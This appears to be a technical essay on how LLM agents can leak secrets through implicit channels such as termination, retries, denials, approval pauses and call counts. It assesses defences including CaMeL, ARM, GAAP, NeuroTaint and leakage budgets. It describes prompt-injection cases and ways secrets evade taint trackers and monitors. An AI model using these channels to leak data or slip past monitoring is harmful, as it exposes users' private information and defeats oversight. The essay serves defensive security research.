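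The bound follows by counting. An observer who watches for *t* outputs can see at most *t* + 1 different endings, while a secret of *N* bits has 2ᴺ possible values. To identify the secret with certainty, the observer therefore needs

*t* ≥ 2ᴺ − 1

If all values of an *N*-bit secret are equally likely, watching *t* outputs raises the chance of a correct guess by at most *t*/2ᴺ. For a 20-bit secret and 1,000 outputs, that is about 0.1 percentage points.

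Each extra bit in a secret doubles the time needed to leak it. Askarov and colleagues leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds on a 3 GHz computer. They estimated that a credit card number, which has about 50 bits, would take 18.5 days, and they considered it infeasible to leak a 128-bit key.

Agents make calls far more slowly than that program counted, so one run won't reveal a cryptographic key this way. But one run could reveal the diagnosis behind the clinic booking, because four possible diagnoses amount to two bits, which take only 2² − 1 = 3 calls to signal. If an assistant posts three routine calendar entries and can get stuck before any of them, it may post zero, one, two or three entries, and each count can correspond to a different clinic.

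### What happens when the program runs again?

The bound covers a single run. In *Multi-run security* (2011), Birgisson and Sabelfeld considered attackers who can rerun a program with new input each time. If the attacker's input selects one bit of an *N*-bit secret, and that bit decides whether the run finishes, then *N* runs reveal the whole secret. Using a program that Jif had certified, they leaked about one bit per second, fast enough to reveal a card number in less than a minute instead of 18.5 days.

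Their remedy is a rule that secret data and attacker-controlled data may not jointly influence whether a program finishes. A loop may depend on the secret alone, because every rerun then gives the same answer. It may also depend on the attacker's input alone, because that reveals nothing about the secret. They prove that if the secret stays the same, a program obeying the rule leaks at most one bit across all its reruns.

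Agents would find this rule hard to follow, because once a model has read both the hospital's letter and a stranger's email, either could influence whether it makes a call that a check will stop. Parallel work causes the same problem as reruns. Birgisson and Sabelfeld describe a program with one thread for each bit of a secret. Each thread either gets stuck or reports back, so a single run reveals the whole secret. An agent that hands work to several sub-agents at once could leak information in the same way.

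### CaMeL's retry loop

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can put repeated questions to a secret within one task. The problem lies outside the interpreter that tracks labels:

1. The planning model writes a program, and the interpreter runs it.
2. If a policy check refuses a call, the attempt fails. Whether this happens can depend on a secret.
3. Ordinary Python code around the interpreter notices the failure and requests another program.
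4. The interpreter starts the new program with clean labels, although a secret may have caused the failure that led to it.

Each attempt leaks one bit by revealing whether the check blocked it. Most information-flow systems, including LLMbda, tolerate one such bit per run. But nothing tracks CaMeL's loop, so each attempt can use the last answer to test something new. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possible balances. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but Garby and colleagues say this provides no formal guarantee. Censoring also can't hide that an attempt failed.

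To extract a whole balance, the planner or the code around it would have to vary its questions on purpose. A planner that is only correcting its own mistakes would probably reveal a few bits at most, but a few bits can be enough to disclose a diagnosis.

The obvious fix is to carry the labels over from one attempt to the next, but then once a failed attempt has read restricted data, every later program carries that data's label, including the one that finally works. Checks may then block most of what that program needs to do. Randori avoids this because it retries only on invented data, so the number of attempts can't depend on the real balance.

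Garby and colleagues say this keeps the agent from getting stuck partway through the real task. They also report that practice runs never raise information-flow errors, so a check could still stop the final program on the real account. An observer would then see how far the program got, but the agent wouldn't try again.

### When the agent passes on what a denial taught it

Sometimes an agent's later action reveals a refusal that only the agent saw. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows planted text and tries to read a protected system file. The policy denies the request and returns no data. But if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and report this in a short email. The email contains nothing from the file, so a filter or taint tracker lets it through.

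Chinaei defines causality laundering using a provenance graph, which records an agent's calls and the data they return. The pattern occurs when all of these conditions hold:

1. The enforcement layer denies an action *a*ᵈ at time *t*ᵈ.
2. A later action *a*ˢ, at time *t*ˢ > *t*ᵈ, has an observable effect, such as sending data out.
3. No path of successfully returned data leads from *a*ᵈ to *a*ˢ.
4. The denial influences *a*ˢ. The agent would have behaved differently if *a*ᵈ had not occurred, or if the agent had not seen the denial.

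An attacker can also collect many denials to learn what the system protects, for example by having the agent try a long list of files. Or the agent can pass the result through a harmless tool, such as a calculator, so that the final message doesn't resemble the original request.

The fourth condition compares the actual run with one that never happened, so a monitor can't check it by watching the agent. All four conditions can also hold when no secret leaks. For example, they hold if an agent can't save a report in one shared folder and saves it in another, even if everyone already knows who may use each folder.

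### ARM's extra edge

Chinaei's defence, ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), sits between the agent and its tools and builds the provenance graph as the agent works. Edges link each call to the data it returned and each piece of data to the calls that use it. ARM also adds a node for every denied call and draws a "counterfactual" edge from that node to the agent's next call, whatever that call is. It thus uses the order of calls, which a monitor can check, as its test of influence. ARM refuses a call if any path to it in the graph contains a counterfactual edge.

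Chinaei ran three scripted attacks against ARM and against a version with a simpler provenance check. ARM blocked all three, while the simpler version missed them all. Each check took under a millisecond. Only one attack involved a denial. The other two tested whether ARM could follow untrusted data through an intermediate tool and distinguish trusted from untrusted fields in one result. The tests didn't use a language model, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

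The denial test is also weaker evidence than it seems. ARM refused to read the file because its path matched a fixed list of protected locations, so it would have refused whether or not the file existed. The follow-up email's claim that the file existed was therefore a guess. The test shows that ARM can catch a message sent straight after a denial, but that message contained no secret. An experiment that Chinaei cites is better evidence that agents learn from refusals. In it, leading models inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

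The paper acknowledges that linking a denial only to the next call will block some harmless calls and can miss information that an agent passes on several steps later. The published algorithm also records ARM's own refusals as denials. Unless the software makes an exception, the call after a refused call would then get its own edge and fail too, as would each call after that.

ARM can even create a leak through the termination channel. Suppose one of its rules denies the email in the bank plan. ARM then also refuses the next call, the newsletter, but only when the balance is high. The outsider sees that the newsletter is missing, just as when the whole run stops. The paper presents ARM mainly as protection for integrity and doesn't claim noninterference, so this leak doesn't contradict it.

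### What does each response leave visible?

The table shows how the main responses apply to the bank plan. The outsider is not allowed to learn the balance, and the system detects that the email would reveal something about it.

| Response to the forbidden email | Low balance | High balance | What the outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run, as LLMbda does | Newsletter | Nothing | The missing newsletter |
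| Continue with a labelled error, as GAAP does after a recorded "no" | Newsletter | Newsletter | At most a slight delay |
| Pause and ask the user, as GAAP does with no decision on record | Newsletter at once | Newsletter after the user answers, plus "Hello" if the user agrees | The pause, even if the user refuses |
| Retry with clean labels, as CaMeL does | Newsletter | A late newsletter, or none | The delay, or signs of several attempts |
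| Reject the plan before it runs, as SPA does | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing about the balance |

Stopping is simple, and each run reveals only the point at which it stopped. That is too little information to expose a long key in one run, but it can be enough to expose a diagnosis.

GAAP lets more of the task continue after a refusal. A blocked call returns a "block error" with its own label, and the plan keeps running. Stanley and colleagues say that this prevents an attacker from observing the refusal. If the plan later tests the error to decide what to do, GAAP treats the test like any other secret condition.

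This also handles much of what ARM was built for, and does so more precisely. GAAP's label records which secret the error may depend on and follows the error through later steps, but it doesn't apply to the newsletter. GAAP also carries the label into any new plan, which CaMeL's retry loop doesn't do. Because the new plan carries the label, it may be able to do very little in public.

### Approval as a signal

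GAAP hides a refusal well only if it already knows the user's answer, because otherwise it stops to ask. It checks each call when the run reaches it, so in the bank plan it asks only if the balance is high. The newsletter is then delayed until the user answers, perhaps for hours. An outsider who knows when it normally arrives can infer from the delay that the agent had something to ask about, even if the user says no. Stanley and colleagues list the timing of the user's prompts among the things GAAP doesn't hide, but they don't list these pauses.

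Stored decisions make the pauses rarer. On one demanding task, they cut GAAP's questions from 57 to 7. If a user allows a disclosure "just once", GAAP doesn't store the answer, so the pause returns next time.

GAAP could avoid much of this signal by asking the user before the first call. It has the whole plan by then, so it could ask about every email the plan might send, and the wait would no longer depend on the balance. The user would have to answer some questions about branches that never run. If the agent writes a new plan partway through, after reading private data, GAAP would still have to ask new questions then, and their timing could reveal something about that data.

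### Limits on retries

A cap on retries limits how much information can leak but doesn't prevent the leak. Baya, the web agent, may rewrite its program up to three times, for a total of four attempts. An observer who can count the attempts can distinguish five outcomes, since the agent may succeed on any of the four or on none. If the secret is a diagnosis and it controls the errors, the observer can tell four possible diagnoses apart.

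Garby and colleagues warn that an agent that gets stuck partway through a task and starts again can repeat actions it has already taken. If it sent a newsletter before the failing step, for example, an outsider may be able to count the retries by counting the copies.

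## Can rerunning the agent show that a secret shaped its choice?

Rerunning an agent can show that a secret shaped its choice if the effect is large. Small effects can take hundreds of runs to detect, and no number of runs can prove that a secret had no effect.

Labels show which data could have influenced a call. To find out whether particular data did, a tester can replace it with neutral content, rerun the agent and compare the two sets of actions. In the clinic example, the tester swaps the hospital's letter for one that reports nothing unusual. If the Quayside booking disappears, the letter shaped the choice. This counterfactual test applies the definition of noninterference directly, though only to the letters the tester tries. It also works when the agent chooses between harmless words and copies nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes measuring influence this way.

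### NeuroTaint's causal check

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that searches the log of an agent's run for information flows. The user first lists the "sources", tools whose results an attacker might control, such as web search, and the "sinks", tools that can do damage, such as one that sends email.

The paper's term for an implicit flow is "implicit control influence". Let Π be the actual run, and let Π′ be the run in which neutral content replaces the result of source *i*. The source implicitly influences a later sink call *j* if nothing from its result appears in the call's arguments, even reworded, and

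tool*ⱼ* ∉ Π′ or args*ⱼ* in Π′ ≠ args*ⱼ* in Π

In words, with neutral content the agent would have skipped the call or made it with different arguments.

NeuroTaint runs its causal check only if three conditions hold:

1. The agent calls a sink.
2. Four text comparisons, which look for copied or reworded material, find nothing from a source in the call's arguments.
3. NeuroTaint's record of the run connects at least one source to the call. This record carries over between sessions, so a source can be a note that the agent saved days earlier.

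NeuroTaint then makes a second version of the agent's history, replacing the source's result with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found". It gives both versions to a judge model and prompts it to predict whether the agent would still make the same call in the second. The judge returns a yes or no, a reason, and a confidence between 0 and 1, which is its own estimate rather than a measured probability. NeuroTaint counts a "no" as an implicit flow.

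### Running the agent or predicting it

The judge is prompted for a prediction, but the same paper describes a real rerun. In one example, a planted "policy update" email makes an agent forward messages to an attacker. NeuroTaint replaces the email and "re-queries the agent", which no longer forwards anything. The paper doesn't explain how the two procedures are related. Its cost figures refer to queries to the auditor's model, which suggests the experiments relied mainly on prediction.

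Rerunning the agent samples its behavior, while a prediction is another model's estimate of that behavior. The prediction is easy when the agent has sent data to a stranger's website, because it probably wouldn't have done that unprompted. It is much harder when the agent chose one ordinary calendar slot over another. A single yes-or-no prediction also can't show that a secret made a call slightly more likely.

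Several tools for debugging agents rerun the agent with one step changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for one step of a failed run and reruns everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same randomized agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The title of another paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), states the need for real reruns. These tools look for the step that caused a failure, but a tester could use the same procedures to look for the data that shaped a visible action. The tester would need simulated tools, because a rerun with real ones might book a second appointment.

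### What TaintBench measured

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as detected if a tool flagged it in at least three runs.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
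|---|---|---|
| Implicit flows found, out of 40 | 37 (0.925) | 17 (0.425) |
| All flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |

We can learn little about secrets from these results, because TaintBench treats sources as untrusted content, and its examples of implicit flows involve planted text that gets the agent to do something it would not otherwise do. If a private letter decided a close choice between two routine actions, its effect would be much harder to detect.

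Some of the "implicit" cases may be partly explicit. In the paper's main example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to a web address, and the agent does so. The address appears in both the search result and the agent's call, so a tracker that follows copied text could have caught this flow.

The researchers labelled the scenarios themselves, although they fixed the labels before comparing the tools. They labelled each scenario by whether it was designed to produce a flow, not by whether a rerun confirmed one. This difference mattered when stronger models ran the agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the labelled flows, partly because the agent never carried out some of the attacks.

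The baseline is a weak stand-in for FIDES, the label-tracking system from Costa and colleagues. It received the same lists of sources and sinks as NeuroTaint and treated a known path from a source tool to a sink tool as evidence of a flow. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks. The basic planner in FIDES labels everything the model writes after reading untrusted data, so it should flag all 40 implicit cases if the sources are labelled correctly, though it would also raise many false alarms. The comparison shows that NeuroTaint beats a simple path rule, but it doesn't show that NeuroTaint finds flows a context label would miss.

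### Dropping labels that don't matter

Estimates of influence can also reduce over-tainting while an agent is running. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a method that keeps only the labels of documents that mattered to an output:

1. The model produces an output *y* from the full set of documents *C*.
2. The system considers a less restrictive label *L*′ and sets aside every document that *L*′ does not cover. It then measures how well the remaining documents *C*′ account for the same output.
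3. If the loss is small enough, the model runs again on *C*′ alone. The system returns the new output with the label *L*′ and discards the old one.

The condition in step 3 is

*U*(*y* | *C*) − *U*(*y* | *C*′) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance and *U* is higher when the model finds the output less surprising. The second run protects against bad estimates. If the system wrongly decides that a secret document was irrelevant, the new output still can't repeat anything from it, because the model didn't read it that time.

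The researchers tested this on 40 handwritten agent conversations with trusted and untrusted search results. In 20 of them, the untrusted results were unnecessary. The method recognised this in 17 of the 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. Asking the models which documents had mattered was right in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the large one. The gap was wider in a test where each question came with 14 separately labelled documents. The method found exactly the right combinations 86% of the time, compared with 2% and 13% for asking the models. Newer models may judge influence better than these old ones, but the results are a reason for caution about NeuroTaint's judge.

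*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every step an agent takes. Before each step, a "screener" picks out the parts of the history that the step needs. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts, hides everything with a more restrictive label, and lets the agent choose its next call based on what remains. If the policy doesn't permit that call under the combined label, RTBAS asks the user.

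One version of the screener is a language model that reads the history and names the relevant parts. The other uses a small open model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. A small network then uses these scores to classify each part as relevant or not, with 81% accuracy on test data.

Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping, with private data in the agent's history. Asking the user about every call meant asking unnecessarily in 11 tasks. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks with the language-model screener and in 6 with the attention screener. With either screener, it failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. They argue that such mistakes harm the agent's performance on the task rather than security, because the agent works without the hidden data.

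That argument holds for copied data, but both designs still allow an implicit flow. The published algorithms imply this, although neither paper tests it. Suppose that after reading the hospital's letter, the assistant's next step is to post the staff lunch if the result is good and to book a clinic if it is bad. The lunch entry doesn't need the letter, so the system drops the letter's label and posts the entry. The booking needs the letter, so it keeps the label and the check blocks it. Colleagues then see the lunch entry only after a good result. The entry contains nothing from the letter, but the system decided to treat it as public after examining the secret. With two possible labels, the decision can reveal up to one bit at each step. A system that runs a secret-free copy from the start avoids this problem.

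### Testing tool calls as they happen

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses real reruns to block prompt injection. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the model a second time on the same history, with all outside content rewritten to weaken its commands. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending one. The original call goes ahead only if an equivalent call appears in the second run. Exact copies pass automatically, and a judge model decides whether calls to the same tool with different arguments are equivalent.

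AttriGuard stopped all the standard attacks tested on four models, but it used about twice the usual number of tokens. Attacks tuned against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5.

This method would not catch the clinic leak, because its rewriting preserves facts. The diagnosis is still there in the second run, so the agent books Quayside again and the call passes. He and colleagues intend this, since facts can legitimately affect what an agent does. In one of their examples, a web page's language decides whether an email goes to Alice or to Bob. A test of whether a secret shaped the choice would have to change the facts.

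The two kinds of test also differ in whether authorisation matters. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) examines a score that compares how strongly the user's request and outside text each support an action. In one example, a user authorises a payment to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate lookup tool. Across 24 such pairs, getting the value from the tool always made the same authorised action look more like an attack. On average, this change of source moved the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. The score therefore raises false alarms when used to defend against injection. Influence is the right thing to measure for confidentiality, because observers learn from it whether or not the user authorised the action.

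*GIF* (2026) measures influence by making small changes to a model's numerical representation of a passage, rather than replacing text, and checking how far the distribution of outputs shifts. Because it tests only small changes, it may not capture what happens when one diagnosis replaces another.

### What counts as neutral content?

Noninterference requires comparing every possible letter with every other, but a placeholder gives only one comparison. Suppose the assistant posts the staff lunch unless the letter is bad. The letter is good, so the assistant posts the lunch. It does the same when the tester replaces the letter with "No relevant information found", so the test detects no influence. But colleagues who know this habit can infer from the entry that the result wasn't bad. To find the leak, the tester would have to substitute a realistic letter with a bad result. To cover the clinic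 bookings, the tester would need one letter for each diagnosis.

A placeholder can also cause false alarms. If the assistant writes "letter received" in the calendar whatever the letter contains, the placeholder makes the entry disappear even though the entry reveals nothing about the diagnosis. Even the words around the evidence can change the agent's action. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, marked the same statement as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. When the statement contradicted the correct action, changing only this marker changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases.

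The agent's earlier actions can also hide a secret's influence. Suppose the assistant reads the letter, looks up Quayside's opening hours and then makes the booking. If the tester replaces only the letter, the agent may still book Quayside because the search remains in the history. NeuroTaint changes only the source in its second history, and AttriGuard keeps the agent's past actions fixed, so both could miss the letter's influence. AttriGuard fixes these actions because two free runs can diverge through harmless differences in planning. Rerunning everything after the letter avoids the problem but adds this noise, so the tester needs more runs.

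### Two sources with the same secret

NeuroTaint replaces sources one at a time. If a decision needs two sources together, replacing either one changes it, so the test detects both. But suppose the hospital's letter and an email from the worker's doctor both mention the blood cancer. If either one is replaced, the assistant still books Quayside because of the other. Neither test detects any influence, although the secret determined the choice.

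The tester can find this by removing both. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the agent books Quayside when it has the sources in *S*, and 0 otherwise. One measure of how two sources *a* and *b* interact is

*v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}) + *v*(∅)

Here it equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Zero would mean that the effects of the two sources simply add. Liao and colleagues extend this measure to larger groups. They tested every combination of eight pieces of evidence, which takes 2⁸ = 256 versions of each prompt. That is practical for a benchmark but would take a lot of compute for an agent with dozens of emails in its history.

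Their results include cases where one source hid the influence of another. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model acted correctly with all the evidence, made a mistake when one valid item was removed, and acted correctly again when the unauthorised items were also removed. Removing only the unauthorised items from the full prompt would not have revealed their influence. The tasks were designed to provoke such conflicts, so the rate in ordinary use may be different.

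### A call that never happens

NeuroTaint runs its causal check only after a sink call, and AttriGuard returns the agent's answer unchecked if the agent proposes no call. So neither can detect a secret that leaks through the absence of a call, as when the calendar stays empty after a good letter.

For a similar reason, a judge can miss a leak through the number of calls. Suppose a serious finding leads the agent to make six identical entries and a neutral letter leads it to make one. The judge considers one call at a time, so for each of the six it could correctly answer that the agent would make that call anyway.

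To cover both cases, a tester has to start from the secret rather than from a call. After each task that reads the letter, the tester reruns the task with other letters and compares everything colleagues could see, including an empty calendar.

### How many runs does it take?

Take again the assistant that adds a joke to the calendar after 60% of bad results and 50% of good ones. If a tester runs it once with each letter, the two runs disagree about the joke with probability

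0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

If the letter had no effect and the joke appeared in half of all runs, the two runs in a pair would also disagree with probability 0.5. A mismatch in one pair is therefore no evidence that the letter affected the joke.

The tester can score each pair 1 if the joke appears only after the bad letter, −1 if only after the good letter, and 0 otherwise. The average score over *n* pairs estimates the difference in frequency, which is 0.1. If the runs are independent, each score has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so the standard error of the average is 0.7/√*n*.

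A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To meet it, the difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

0.1 ≥ 2.8 × 0.7/√*n*, so *n* ≥ (2.8 × 0.7/0.1)² ≈ 384.2

The tester needs 385 pairs, or 770 runs. By the same formula, detecting a larger change, from 50% to 70%, takes 91 pairs, while detecting a smaller one, from 50% to 55%, takes 1,561. If the assistant books Quayside in 90% of runs with the real letter and never without it, five pairs are usually enough. So TaintBench's five runs per scenario are reasonable for planted instructions that an agent nearly always follows, but they would almost never reveal the joke's effect.

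A test that finds no leak only limits how large a leak could be. If the joke appears equally often in 385 pairs, the true difference could still be about 7 percentage points in either direction. A test can also miss leaks in anything the tester doesn't measure. *AgentSecBench*, which compares paired runs with harmful and harmless content, counts how often an exact marker appears in the output, and notes that a count of zero doesn't rule out leakage because the model could disclose the same secret in other words. Likewise, a tester who compares only calendar entries won't notice that a bad letter changes the order of the agent's web searches.

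## How much can leak, and how can the leak be limited?

If an observer can tell *n* of an agent's traces apart, one run can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits about a secret. This ceiling holds whatever the model does, and calculating it requires no reruns. The choice among four clinics can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Making no booking is a fifth possible outcome, which raises the ceiling to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

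### How fast does the ceiling rise?

Each further step multiplies the number of possible traces. If an agent takes six steps, and at each step the observer sees one of four calls or no call, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible traces, which can leak at most 13.9 bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so six steps are enough to reveal one.

This calculation assumes that the observer notices when the agent skips a step, for example because it acts once an hour. An observer with a poorer view can distinguish fewer traces:

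| What the observer sees | Distinguishable traces | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The call, or the silence, at each step | 15,625 | 13.9 |
| The calls in order, without the silences | 5,461 | 12.4 |
| The total for each of the four calls | 210 | 7.7 |
| The total number of calls | 7 | 2.8 |
| Whether there was any call | 2 | 1 |

Hiding the silences helps less than one might expect. With 5,461 possible traces, an observer could still guess a random PIN correctly up to 55% of the time. If the observer sees only the four totals, that figure drops to 2%.

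An honest task usually leaks far less than the maximum. The clinic assistant could fill the calendar in thousands of ways, but its task needs only five of them. It also makes the same calendar entry for many different letters, so the Quayside entry doesn't reveal the blood counts or the doctor's comments. Some differences between runs are random, so colleagues can't learn anything about the letter from them.

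An attacker who plants text in the agent's context can get much closer, because the text can assign a meaning to every visible option, including those the task would never use. The main limits are then how accurately the model follows this code and how well the observer can read it. Liang and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy for link choices. At that rate, six choices in a row would all come through correctly about 68% of the time if errors were independent.

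### What does a leaked bit tell the observer?

A number of bits is useful only if it says something about the observer's chance of learning the secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that the usual measure of the time often failed this test. That measure was based on Shannon entropy, the average number of bits it takes to transmit a value. In a version of Smith's example, two programs each receive a random 32-bit number:

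- Program A publishes the number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1.
- Program B always publishes the last five bits.

By Shannon's measure, A leaks 4.2 bits and B leaks 5. However, someone watching A learns the entire number one time in eight, while someone watching B has about a one in 134 million chance of guessing it.

Smith therefore started from the guess itself. Let *V*(*S*) be the chance of guessing the secret *S* in one try before seeing anything, which is the probability of its most likely value. After seeing the output *O*, the observer picks the secret that best explains it, and the average chance of being right is

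*V*(*S* | *O*) = Σₒ maxₛ *P*(*o* | *s*) *P*(*s*)

The min-entropy leakage is log₂ [*V*(*S* | *O*) / *V*(*S*)]. A leak of *b* bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2ᵇ. By this measure, program A leaks about 29 bits, and B still leaks 5.

If a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. In every other case that number is a ceiling. No *P*(*s*) is larger than *V*(*S*), so

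*V*(*S* | *O*) ≤ *V*(*S*) × Σₒ maxₛ *P*(*o* | *s*)

and each term in the sum is at most 1. This is why counting traces also works for a language model that chooses at random.

Min-entropy leakage is still an average, so it can be small even when a rare disclosure is serious. Suppose 1% of letters report a blood cancer, and the assistant adds a calendar entry only for those. A colleague can be right 99% of the time by always guessing "no cancer", and 100% of the time by checking the calendar. The leak is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, even though the colleague can now be certain of the diagnosis of any worker who gets an entry.

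Researchers later generalised the measure to cover observers who care more about some secrets than others. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) sets out this generalisation, called *g*-leakage, which replaces the chance of a correct guess with the observer's expected gain. Suppose that correctly identifying a cancer is worth 99 points and correctly ruling one out is worth 1. Before looking at the calendar, the colleague can expect to gain 0.99 points from either guess. After looking, the colleague is always right and gains 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98 points on average. The expected gain has doubled, so the same calendar leaks a full bit by this measure.

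The calendar can't leak more than 1 bit to any observer. Its two visible outcomes limit min-entropy leakage to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) restates the "miracle" theorem, under which the largest possible *g*-leakage never exceeds the largest possible min-entropy leakage, however the observer's guesses are scored. A designer who doesn't know what observers care about should therefore rely on this upper bound and distrust a small average.

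Another option is to judge a program by its most revealing output. Smith considers one such measure not very useful because it rates a password checker, which completely confirms a lucky guess, as badly as a program that publishes the password. The objection is weaker for the calendar because the revealing entry appears once in a hundred letters, whereas a guess at a good password may have a one-in-billions chance of being right. It makes sense to list each visible trace with its probability and what it would reveal.

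### How much can LLMbda leak by not finishing?

LLMbda's noninterference theorem does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes, but Garby and colleagues prove a bound on how much the finished outcomes can reveal. If a program gets stuck in 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with the other, the distance between the two distributions of finished outcomes is at most 0.03, the average of the two rates.

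An observer who can also see that a run got stuck may learn more than this. Garby and colleagues don't give a limit for that observer, but one follows from their proof. The distribution *ω* in that proof is at least as large as the probability of every finished outcome under every secret, and it adds up to at most 1. The sum in Smith's ceiling is therefore at most 1 for the finished outcomes. Getting stuck is one more outcome, so if *d* is the highest probability of getting stuck under any secret,

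min-entropy leakage ≤ log₂(1 + *d*)

For *d* = 0.04 the limit is 0.06 bits per run, and for any *d* it is at most 1 bit. But *d* has to be low for every secret. An agent that works well on ordinary letters but always gets stuck on a cancer diagnosis has a low overall failure rate, yet *d* = 1.

Neither limit covers information that a program deliberately releases, or an email that it sends before the run ends.

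### Short answers and a running total

Some tasks require a visible action to depend on a secret, so the designer has to decide how much dependence to allow. One way is the short answers that FIDES can demand from a quarantined model. The planner specifies the form of the answer, and the software that generates the model's text permits only words that fit. Costa and colleagues rank the possible forms by how much they can carry:

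yes/no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

Each label records the form of the data as well as its secrecy and trust, so a policy can be more lenient with short answers. For example, when the planner schedules a meeting from an email, it reads only whether the email contains a request. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes on without reading it.

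A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice from a list of three carries at most 1.6 bits. FIDES doesn't add these amounts up when it combines labels. It keeps the less restricted form, so two yes-or-no answers together are still labeled "yes/no". Fourteen such answers can distinguish 16,384 values, enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, without changing the label.

How quickly the answers reveal a secret depends on the questions. Smith compares asking whether the secret equals a guess with asking whether it is larger than the guess. Fourteen questions of the form "Is the PIN 4821?" divide the possible PINs into only 15 groups and raise the chance of naming a random PIN from 0.01% to 0.15%, whereas fourteen of the form "Is the PIN above 5,000?" can identify it with certainty. Each answer reveals at most 1 bit in both cases, so a system that considers only the form of the answers has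 to assume the faster leak.

A budget would limit the total leak across questions. For each question, the system adds log₂ of the number of allowed answers to a running total, and it refuses any question that would take the total above *B* bits. The planner can then receive at most 2ᴮ different series of answers, even if it chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. With a budget of 3 bits, the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. The total has to carry over to retries, later sessions and sub-agents, because otherwise each of them starts with a new budget.

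A leakage budget suits cases where the secret is large and the task needs only a few facts from it. Even a small budget can reveal all of a small secret, since 2 bits are enough to identify one of four diagnoses. An agent that has to follow the instructions in a private file would soon use up its budget.

The query tool exists, but Costa and colleagues did not test the restricted answer forms because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. Their published algorithm also keeps no running total. Foerster and colleagues' cap of five uses for each hidden value is the closest thing to a budget. If each use returns a yes or no, five uses can still distinguish 32 possibilities.

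LLMbda's *endorse* command, which marks untrusted values as trusted, has no such limit by default, but a program can restrict it to a fixed list of *n* values. The programmer has to write the list into the program, because the limit of log₂ *n* bits wouldn't hold if the list could grow during a run. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of that limit to future work. For values that don't fit on a list, such as account numbers, they suggest a bit budget.

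### Making the same calls every time

An agent can also hide its choice by making every call that any branch might need, which turns a branching plan into a fixed list of calls. If the letter determines which of four clinics' web pages the assistant needs, the assistant can fetch all four each time and use one. If a serious finding takes six calendar entries and a minor one takes one, the assistant has to post six in both cases.

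This gives noninterference for those calls, provided that the dummy calls look exactly like the real ones, with the same kinds of arguments and the same timing. The agent must also not reveal later which call was real, for example by sending a second request to Quayside's site but none to the other three.

The method is practical for reading public pages. An agent that might make any of four calls at each of six steps would make 24 calls instead of at most six. The method works much less well for actions with consequences. Paying four people to hide which one the agent owes makes no sense. Booking all four clinics takes appointments away from other patients, and cancelling three of the bookings afterwards would reveal the fourth. A loop needs a fixed maximum number of iterations, and the assistant that acknowledges complaints would have to send extra replies to somebody.

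FIDES, GAAP, SPA and LLMbda don't add dummy calls. Jeong and colleagues tested decoy questions for research agents. These are weaker than dummy calls because they only mix other sites in with the real ones, so the set of sites still depends on the user's question.

### Letting a permitted recipient decide

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to make the decision. The assistant could forward every letter to the hospital's booking desk, which already knows the result. The desk would choose a clinic, if the worker needs one, and tell the worker privately. The assistant would make the same single call for every letter, so someone watching its calls would learn nothing about the diagnosis.

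This method helps only if the recipient's own actions stay private. If the desk put the appointment in the work calendar, colleagues would learn as much as before. It also needs a recipient who is allowed to know the secret and able to act on it. It can't help when the people who mustn't know the secret are the ones who need the result, for example, when colleagues have to plan around the worker's absence.

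*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent system with some of the necessary parts. A trusted gateway replaces private values with reference numbers before the language model sees them. The model plans with these numbers and with summaries, and a separate trusted program authorises and carries out the actions. If that program included a tool that took the letter's number and chose the clinic itself, the model could make the same call for every letter. But a summary such as "follow-up needed" would let the secret influence the model's decisions again.

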